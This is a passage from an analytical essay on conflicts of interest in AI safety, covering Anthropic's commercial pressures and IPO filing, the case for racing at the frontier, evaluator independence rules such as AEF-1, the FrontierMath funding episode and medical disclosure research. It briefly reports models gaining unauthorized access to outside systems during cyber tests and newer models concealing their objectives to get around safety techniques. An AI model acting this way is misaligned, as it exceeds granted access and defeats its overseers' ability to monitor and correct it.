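The same article contains a small piece of evidence on the other side. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, receives most of its funding from Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor. It has nonetheless lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, which counts in its favor. But it still consistently ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, which could mean that Anthropic deserves first place or that the ratings are slightly generous. Ratings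 of the same companies by a group with no such donor would help show which explanation is right.

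## Commercial interests of safety-branded labs

A nonprofit usually has an indirect financial stake in AI, but a safety-branded lab earns revenue from its own model if it decides the model is safe enough to sell. Outsiders learned a lot about the size of such interests in October 2026, when Anthropic filed its Form S-1, the document in which an American company describes its business, finances and risks before it first sells shares to the public.

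### What a lab gains from a better model

Better models bring in more revenue, and a lab whose models fall behind can see weaker sales within months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its growth had slowed, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links partly to a period when its models compared less well with OpenAI's.

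Founders and staff gain through their shares. Anthropic went public at a $1.5 trillion valuation, about 55% above the $965 billion of its last private funding round in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading.

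The co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity weakens this interest but does not remove it. At the offering price, the 20% they are keeping was worth $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each. A 10% rise in the share price would add about $400 million to the average founder's remaining stake. The pledge also does not reduce their voting control, because a special share with no economic value gives the founders 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

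A leading lab can also raise enormous sums and spend them on computing. Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Rijo reports that the company has committed to $895.4 billion of computing, about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of these contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their usage quickly. A missed obligation could also trigger defaults on other agreements.

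These contracts may put more pressure on Anthropic's judgment than its founders' wealth does. Founders can give away their shares, but the company would still owe the minimum payments if it stopped selling a model for safety reasons. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the offering, so it could probably afford a short pause but not one of several years.

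Building the most capable systems brings a lab recruits and influence, which don't appear in its financial accounts. Many researchers want to work on those systems, and officials want advice from the people who build them. A lab that fell to fifth place in capability would probably lose some recruits and influence, so even an executive who doesn't care about money has a reason to keep up.

### What Anthropic told its investors

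Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company must also consider people its conduct materially affects.

This legal form can cost shareholders money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's very high offer for Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. But experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure public benefit. The duty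 makes it easier for the board to sacrifice profit but seldom forces it to.

Anthropic's S-1 filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, including one about a sacrifice the company has already made. Anthropic refused to agree that the US military could use its models for any lawful purpose, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company warns the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers may delay or cancel purchases.

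Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It conceded that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures, as Mills reports. The company disclosed this conflict of interest in a document for which it is legally liable.

Still, risk factors are weak evidence of sincerity because they protect the company that writes them. Shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger the company hid, but they have a much weaker case if it warned them. A well-advised but insincere lab would have included many of the same warnings. Specific admissions are stronger evidence, such as Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests.

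Mills considers the filing's warnings the most extreme in any such filing, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Both can be right, since Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz compares it with Anthropic's other statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

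### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has much the same interests. It is also a public benefit corporation, and by September 2026 it was preparing its own share offering. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that they are growing fast while assuring governments that their models are not too risky. That month OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but initially limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

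Google DeepMind is harder to assess because it belongs to Alphabet and has no share price of its own. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so one delayed model would threaten it less than it would threaten Anthropic. But Alphabet has no legal duty to balance profit with a public purpose. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but as Ortutay notes, it was not binding.

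### The argument for being at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders say their mission requires them to compete. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier rather than leave it to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. Amodei calls the influence on norms a "race to the top", in which a lab that behaves well puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. OpenAI similarly argued in its 2018 charter that it had to be on the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough.

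The first premise, that powerful AI is coming anyway, is plausible. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies would carry on. But a strong competitor can still change how soon it comes and how carefully everyone works. Suppose that the first lab to build a superhuman system causes a catastrophe with a probability of 20% if it is careless and 10% if it is careful. If only careless labs compete, the risk is 20%. If a careful lab joins and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, the risk is

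⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 10% ≈ 16.7%.

Joining helps, as long as it doesn't make the race more dangerous. If the extra competition leaves every lab less time for safety work and raises both probabilities by a quarter, the total becomes 20.8%, and the careful lab has made things worse. Any increase above one fifth would do so. These numbers are invented, but anyone who makes the argument relies on some estimate like these.

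*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a defense of the company's decision to release its Claude 3 Opus model in 2024, suggests that competition could slow the AI race. If one company clearly has the best model, investors expect it to charge high prices in a huge market. If several have similar models, investors don't know who will win, so they split their money. This would work if the amount of money for AI were roughly fixed, but Anthropic's record offering suggests that it isn't.

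OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frontier safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which gives some support to the premise that leaders set norms. But *Two Anthropics* points out that shared pressure from regulators could also explain the resemblance. The timing fits both explanations, because Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and within weeks the British government was asking leading labs to publish theirs before a summit. Better evidence for the premise would be a practice that rivals copied when no government was asking for it.

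Less careful labs can also set the norm for safety-branded ones, as they did when Anthropic later dropped a commitment to stop training under certain conditions. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The argument about research is stronger. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that many of its most serious safety concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Later experience supports this: Anthropic says its newer models are better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which nobody could have studied in a model too weak to do it. But researchers can study a frontier model without selling it. Anthropic trained the first Claude in early 2022 and used it for safety research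 before offering it to the public. Selling models matters because it pays for the next one, so the need for frontier research justifies commercial competition only if labs can't get the money or access another way.

Officials probably listen more closely to a company worth $1.5 trillion, but the influence that comes with market value has limits. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic was important enough for its refusal to matter, and the government still punished it with a national security designation. A federal appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, though a lower court had largely sided with the company. A higher market value also gives a lab more to lose from the policies it advises on.

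### What the argument would forbid

Critics object that the argument can justify any step. By its logic, a careful lab has to catch up to stay relevant if rivals are ahead, and has to keep any lead it gains so that it can set norms. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, it matters even more that a careful lab leads. A company that wanted only money would release the same models on the same dates, so a new release is almost no evidence of motive.

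A lab that sincerely held the argument would have little reason to push the frontier forward, because it could do the same research and have the same influence by matching its rivals. It would also have to accept a slowdown that bound everyone. Amodei has called for one, although ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

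Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other labs do not, but will adopt the other measures for slowing down only if the whole industry does. This position is consistent with the argument, but a purely commercial lab might also take it if it expected its rivals to refuse. Anthropic's conduct would be better evidence of its motives once a binding rule had a real chance of passing.

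Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who posts as So8res, proposes another test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you would build it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He thinks a lab that joins the race reluctantly should tell the public plainly how bad the situation is. He complains that when an interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. One evasive interview is weak evidence against someone who has published his own estimate of the danger, but the standard is useful because outsiders can observe whether a lab meets it.

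The labs have named some limits. Anthropic refuses certain military uses. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, according to Amodei, Anthropic also turned away companies under Chinese state control and held back its Mythos model for four months. OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities. All of these limits concern who may use a model or when, and none prevents a lab from training a stronger one.

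Limits on training itself are rarer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing and start assisting if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that it must be willing to let commercial success go whenever the mission requires it, but it names no threshold at which that would happen. Anthropic's critics are most afraid of AI being used to improve AI, but Mowshowitz reports that this is the company's core business plan, and that it has told investors it needs this and expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

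### Did Anthropic say it would not push the frontier?

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic had accepted a much clearer limit. Moskovitz, the early investor, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen described a similar conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones, so as never to give competitors a reason to speed up.

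In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat competing models on most of the common tests. People who had heard about the supposed commitment accused the company of breaking it.

Anthropic's public statements from the time are cautious but contain no such promise. In an early interview, one of its founders said it shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building much bigger models than others. In 2023 the company wrote that it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", and that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. These statements fit Gwern's account, as do the first two generations of Claude, which he judged weaker than OpenAI's best. But TechCrunch reported that Anthropic predicted in a 2023 pitch to investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead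 for anyone to catch.

The replies came mostly from individual employees. One wrote that the strategy had been to think carefully about when to release and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, and that it had never been a rule against advancing the state of the art. He said the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had since replaced this loose approach with explicit conditions. Others remembered a priority at the time rather than a commitment. Another employee reportedly said the belief had been widespread inside the company in 2022.

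Two people talked to Amodei separately and understood the same thing, which is fairly good evidence that he gave that impression. It is weaker evidence that he made a promise, since nobody has published a record of either conversation. The pitch to investors doesn't show whether he made one either, because a lab could lead in private while releasing only its second-best models. But the impression was valuable to Anthropic because it could attract donors, investors and engineers who would have avoided a company that was racing. If Anthropic knew about the misunderstanding, it had a reason not to correct it. Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by writing the policy down and announcing when it changed.

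### Safety as a selling point

Safety can also help a lab make money. A bank doesn't want a model that leaks its customers' data or follows instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email. A lab that prevents such failures can win the bank's business, so the lab's spending on safety may pay for itself and is weak evidence of its motive.

Customers care much less about harm to everyone else. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so strangers would bear most of the damage. Suppose a safety measure costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The measure is worth $10 billion to the public (0.001 × $10 trillion), but at most $1.5 billion to the owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion. A lab that cares about the public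 would pay for it, but one that cares only about its shareholders would not, unless the publicity was worth at least the remaining $1.5 billion. Outsiders can therefore learn more about a lab from this kind of spending than from spending on protections that customers request.

Safety can also drive customers away. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that freely available Chinese models will probably answer questions that American labs' models refuse. She wondered whether the labs would then rethink their guardrails. A lab that kept a safeguard despite losing sales over it would give outsiders better evidence of its motives than a lab whose customers were happy to pay for the safeguard.

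"Safetywashing" means making a product or company look safer than it is, as greenwashing makes one look less harmful to the environment. Researchers also use the word for presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. For example, a more capable model may score higher on a test of truthfulness simply because it can recall more facts. An outsider could check for this by comparing its improvement with that of equally capable models from labs with smaller safety programs.

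Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, makes a broader accusation against Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She says the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and concentrated on future catastrophes instead of addressing harm from existing chatbots. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. Those cases show that Anthropic's safeguards have failed, which is evidence about its competence. To show that the safety work was a veneer, a critic would need evidence about how Anthropic chose it, such as a measure that its safety staff wanted and its managers rejected because no customer would notice.

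## Disclosing conflicts of interest

A conflict-of-interest policy is the written rules on which outside interests an organization's people must declare and what happens after they do. The mildest response is disclosure, which means telling readers about the conflict and letting them judge the work. A stricter response is recusal, which means taking the conflicted person off the work. Medical journals have used such policies since the 1980s. AI evaluators are still drafting theirs, and critics have already found gaps that medicine addressed years ago.

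### What a policy has to settle

The list of interests to declare is the easiest part of a disclosure policy to write. ETR, an American research organization, wrote its *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) Policy* to follow a federal rule on publicly funded health research. The policy covers consulting fees, shares and share options, and patents and royalties. An AI evaluator would need to add free use of a company's models, and should also add job offers, since an offer from a leading lab can be worth far more than a consulting fee.

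Policies also need a look-back period, because a tie can still matter after it ends. The federal rule covers the previous twelve months. Most leading medical journals use a standard form that covers the past three years, and the science journal *PNAS* asks about the past four. In December 2026, a four-year period would reach back almost to the release of ChatGPT, so it would cover most of the people who have ever worked at a large AI lab.

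Disclosure rules usually cover a researcher's spouse or partner and dependent children, who share the researcher's money, as ETR's policy does. They leave out parents, siblings, grown children, housemates and close friends, though many people would find it harder to publish something that ruined a brother than something that cost them a few thousand dollars.

Neither the conflicted person nor a project leader who is short of staff should decide who steps aside. Transluce, the nonprofit evaluator that takes donations from lab employees, requires its employees, board members and closely supervised contractors to report possible conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation meant to provide public accountability. It may then recuse them or have someone check their work more closely. It automatically recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in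 it, directly or through a spouse, equivalent partner or dependent.

That rule depends almost entirely on the word "significant", which Transluce's policy doesn't define. The policy defines "direct equity", but none of its rules use that term. An evaluator with $20,000 of Anthropic shares could honestly think the amount too small to count, even if a reader disagreed. A dollar threshold or a ban on any direct holding would remove the ambiguity.

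The last decision is where to publish the disclosure. Few people who read a report on a model will look for a general page about funding. Transluce promises to publish relevant conflicts alongside its findings, including whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, publishes only a summary of its internal conflict-of-interest policy. The summary shows outsiders that the funder has rules but doesn't let them check whether it followed them.

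### A test or a list

METR promises to mitigate conflicts of interest "where possible" and to disclose the rest in its reports. It considers a tie a conflict if a reasonable outsider who knew everything about it would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman applied the same test to the whole field.

A test like this can catch ties that nobody thought to list. No standard form has a box for sharing a house with a lab's head of safety, but most outsiders would want to know about it. However, insiders have to guess how outsiders would react, and friendships with Anthropic staff come to seem ordinary in a small field where nearly everyone has them. METR could reduce the guesswork by describing a tie, without names, to a few people who have nothing to do with AI and asking for their reaction.

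In a report quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges praises the candor but thinks the statement plays down the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally count as conflicted, and Gyges argues that under rules that strict, METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic. The standard is fair, but auditing is a large profession in which a firm with a conflict can hand the client to a competitor, whereas very few groups could take over from METR.

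Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, has a short list of rules on conflicts of interest and takes the opposite view from METR on company money. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses pay that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. These rules are clear enough for a reader to catch a violation, but Apollo still has a paid contractor's ordinary incentive to be hired again.

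### AEF-1, clause by clause

The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve research organizations whose independence Bak-Coleman questioned. Evaluators who use AEF-1 fill in a checklist and publish it with their results. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters. METR also helped write AEF-1, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), so an organization that the standard covers helped decide how strict it would be.

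Under clause 2.2, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, which is why Transluce wrote the one above. Clause 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". Narrower questions follow, including one about equity stakes (2.4(3)) and one about whether any of the evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors" (2.4(5)).

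Clause 2.2 prohibits an arrangement, while 2.4 only requires the evaluator to disclose it. An evaluator can therefore have serious conflicts and still fully comply with 2.4.

### The gaps Bak-Coleman found

After Bak-Coleman published his first article, people involved in the Forum's project pointed him to AEF-1 as the answer to his criticisms. This is the only response from them that he reports. He read the document and was not reassured. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) lists five gaps in it and notes that almost none of its 39 references come from outside AI, although medicine has a large literature on conflicts of interest.

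His best case is about jobs. Because 2.4(5) covers only simultaneous employment, an evaluator who left the company last month can answer "No", and so can one who has an offer from it in her inbox. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job.
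- A former OpenAI consultant, listed as a contributor to the company's own safety report on its GPT-4o model, later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation of GPT-4o.

The narrow question does miss all three. The general requirement in 2.4 arguably doesn't, since job talks with the company under evaluation are a potential conflict on any ordinary reading. METR seems to have read it that way, because it reported the job talks in the assessment's disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, even though the checklist recorded "No". AEF-1 is still flawed, because people answer the questions the checklist asks, and someone who skims only the checklist would get the wrong impression. Adding one line that asks about jobs, consulting and offers within the past three or four years would fix this.

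A second gap concerns competitors. Clause 2.2 bars only the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, so it would not stop Anthropic from controlling an evaluator that assesses OpenAI. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, clause 2.4(3) requires Goodfire to disclose it, but clause 2.2 does not forbid the arrangement. Bak-Coleman concedes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control. Any bias from a competitor's stake would also make the assessment too harsh rather than too lenient, which is a greater worry for OpenAI than for the public.

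The AI Evaluator Forum set a stricter rule in its open letter of September 18, 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which states that embedded evaluators should not be "owned or governed by frontier AI companies". The plural covers competitors as well as the company under evaluation. The letter is not binding, and it is less clear whether a minority investment counts as ownership.

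To show how conflicts can arise through friends and family, Bak-Coleman imagines a man who gives his shares in a lab to his sister, leaves the lab, and founds an evaluator with money from their father, who had also been asked to invest in the lab. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt on the AEF-1 checklist would identify this conflict. Transluce's automatic recusal would not cover the sister either, because she is neither a spouse nor a dependent. METR's outsider test would easily identify the conflict. A policy could use a list for the common cases and a general test for the rest.

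Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. He is right, and I doubt that any disclosure rule could fix this. Every evaluator that depends on a company's permission has the same hope, so every report would have to admit it, and the admission wouldn't help readers tell timid evaluators from brave ones. Only changing the arrangement would help. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation, including "funding mechanisms" that assure evaluators of support after an unflattering finding. That would protect an evaluator's income, but a company could still decline to renew the evaluator's access and give some other reason.

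Donors to AI evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's revenue figures, for example, have no category for donors who invest in AI companies but never worked at a lab. A nonprofit can't always find out what its donors own, but it could ask anyone who provides more than, say, 5% of its budget whether they hold shares in the companies it evaluates, and publish the answers.

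### How medicine handles the same conflicts

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which is about a page long. The length of the rules matters less than what they require, and medicine is divided on what to require. Journals mostly rely on disclosure, so an author paid by a drug company can publish a trial of its drug as long as she declares the payment.

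Panels that write treatment guidelines are stricter, because doctors act on their recommendations directly. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product covered in the guideline or a competing product. A panelist with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. The Institute of Medicine went further in *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), advising that members with conflicts be a minority of any panel and that the chair have none.

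An AI evaluation that judges a model's risk is more like a guideline than a journal article, because officials and customers may act on the judgment and usually can't see the evidence behind it. The heart associations' compromise would also suit a field with few experts. For example, a former Anthropic engineer could explain to the team how the company trains its models, and someone else could write the conclusion about whether those models are safe.

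### FrontierMath

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, it didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. Models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept the problems secret so that developers couldn't train on the answers, and people trusted the benchmark more than most for that reason.

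On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch updated its paper around the same time to thank OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributing mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing the funding until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the lab. He also said that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train on them.

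The disclosure came in stages. OpenAI knew everything from the start, and some contributors knew part of it. The public learned of OpenAI's funding only after o3's score was out, and learned weeks later that OpenAI had access to the questions. Mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI never had the chance to, and readers of the o3 announcement had no reason to ask whether the company had already seen the questions.

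Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to announce such arrangements publicly. It also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could test models on questions whose answers OpenAI had never had.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, but OpenAI's announced score came from a different version of the model, with more computing power, on a different selection of problems. The gap between the two scores is therefore weak evidence of anything improper. Still, Epoch could not rule out the suspicion, because it had no finished set of withheld problems when the score was announced.

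One of Epoch's remedies, the promise to disclose, lets people decide whether to trust a benchmark. Another, withholding solutions, leaves them less to take on trust, because a company can't train on answers it doesn't have. Epoch could have prevented the worst of the affair if it had adopted a policy in 2024 of signing no contract that stopped it from naming a funder.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

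In the best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate how much money was in each of several jars of coins. These estimators saw each jar briefly and from a distance, while other students, the advisers, could inspect it closely before suggesting an estimate. Estimators always earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, but others earned more when it was too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers had this conflict learned about it.

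| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.50 | $20.20 | $24.20 |
| Average estimate | $14.20 | $16.80 | $18.10 |

When the conflict was disclosed, the advisers exaggerated by another $4. The estimators became more skeptical and went $6.10 below the advice instead of $3.40, but that extra $2.70 didn't make up for the extra exaggeration. The estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and the advisers earned more.

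The experimenters suggest two reasons. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, like the nonprofit in the cheap-talk example. Advisers may also feel that disclosing a conflict gives them permission to exaggerate, since the listener has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found similar effects with estimates of house prices.

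Disclosing a conflict of interest face to face can put social pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict, yet felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure fell when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. This pressure might affect a legislator meeting with a lab's lobbyist, but probably not someone reading an evaluation at home.

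The coin-jar experiment may apply only partly to AI evaluators. Its advisers were students in a one-off game, with no reputation to lose and no colleagues to check their work, whereas an evaluator who exaggerated would risk exposure later. The experiment also couldn't show whether disclosure discourages conflicts of interest, because its advisers couldn't refuse the conflict. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare*, those who knew they would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid having one. This may be the most useful effect of a disclosure rule, since an evaluator that must publish every consulting fee beside its findings may decline some fees to avoid embarrassment.

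### How readers use a disclosure

Disclosures can also lead readers to discount the wrong findings. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent summaries of invented drug trials to American internists, 269 of whom replied. They varied each trial's rigor and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health or no funder.

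The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones. But when a company was named as the funder, the odds that they would rate a trial as more rigorous were 37% lower than when no funder was named, and the odds that they would be more willing to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. Compared with NIH funding, company funding roughly halved the odds of willingness to prescribe. If half the doctors would have prescribed a drug after an NIH trial, only about a third would have after an identical company trial. The effect was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

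Later experiments found much smaller effects. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues (2014) showed about 350 French family doctors summaries of real trials, with or without disclosures of funding and conflicts of interest, and found no evidence that the disclosures had a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts at an emergency medicine journal saw authors' disclosures. The reviewers gave almost the same ratings either way, even to papers whose authors had declared conflicts. Perhaps reviewers who have read a whole paper think they can judge its quality without knowing who funded it. Or they may have ignored information they should have used.

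The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) gives some idea of how much weight readers should give a disclosed funding source. It combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Standard checks for poor methods didn't explain the difference, and the company-funded studies were better at blinding, which means keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

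The internists who marked down even rigorous trials had some reason to, if the usual checks don't detect the bias. A company can run a flawless trial against a weak competing treatment, or leave an unfavorable trial unpublished. An evaluator can similarly choose tests that a model is likely to pass.

How much readers should discount company-funded trials depends on why their results differ from those of independent trials, which readers can't tell from the words "funded by the manufacturer." Suppose half of all new drugs work, and an independent trial favors 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. It will be favorable 50% of the time, and a favorable result should raise a reader's belief that the drug works from 50% to 80%. Company trials are favorable 27% more often, or 63.5% of the time. If this is because they favor 85% of the drugs that work and 42% of those that don't, a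 favorable result should raise belief only to 67%. But if the companies run equally fair trials and pick better drugs, so that 72.5% of theirs work, their trials will also be favorable 63.5% of the time, and a favorable result should leave a reader 91% confident that the drug works.

AI has no equivalent of the Cochrane review. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 of the reports that developers publish with their models, and found that the developers had carried out 68% of them internally. For the rest, it could map only the funding that evaluators and funders chose to disclose. Until someone compares the findings of evaluators with and without industry ties, readers have to guess how much to discount the findings of those with ties. Consistent disclosure would at least make that comparison possible.

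### When someone has to step aside

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to judge how much it matters, so it works best when they can check the findings themselves, as a rival laboratory can by rerunning an experiment. A member of the public who learns that one of Anthropic's evaluators was discussing a job there can't re-examine the company's files, and can only trust the report less, with no way to know how much less. The problem is worse in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

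Recusal would have had little downside in that case if METR had anyone else who could do the work. It would also have spared the evaluator's colleagues from defending conclusions that may have been sound. A sensible rule is to disclose small or old ties and to recuse people who currently hold shares, are in job talks, or have a close relationship with anyone whose work they are judging.

However, recusal only works for individuals. If an evaluator's whole budget or its access to models depends on the company it assesses, replacing one staff member doesn't remove the conflict, and the organization itself needs some separation from the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires some of this separation. Evaluators must hold no shares in the company they assess and must not depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic still picks the evaluators and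 decides whether they meet that standard. The Forum's letter proposes that each lab admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements, so that a conclusion would not rest on one group's ties. This would work only if at least one of the groups could keep operating after losing the lab's goodwill.

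## Boards and trusts meant to be independent

A lab whose whole income depends on AI can give outsiders power over its decisions, since asking one employee to step aside wouldn't resolve its conflict of interest. Anthropic gave the right to elect most of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. OpenAI's commercial business answers to a nonprofit foundation. Both companies present these arrangements as a reason to believe that profit won't decide everything.

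To judge whether such a body could stop its company from doing something dangerous, an outsider can ask six questions:

1. Who appoints its members? Someone who owes a seat to the chief executive may hesitate to oppose him.
2. Who can remove them? Members who could lose their seats over one unpopular vote will be tempted not to cast it.
3. Who can amend its powers? A veto is worth little if the people it restrains can vote to abolish it.
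4. Who can enforce its powers in court? If management ignores the body, somebody needs the legal right to sue.
5. What does it get to know? Directors can't object to a test result that nobody showed them.
6. Has it ever overruled management? A power that nobody has used may not work.

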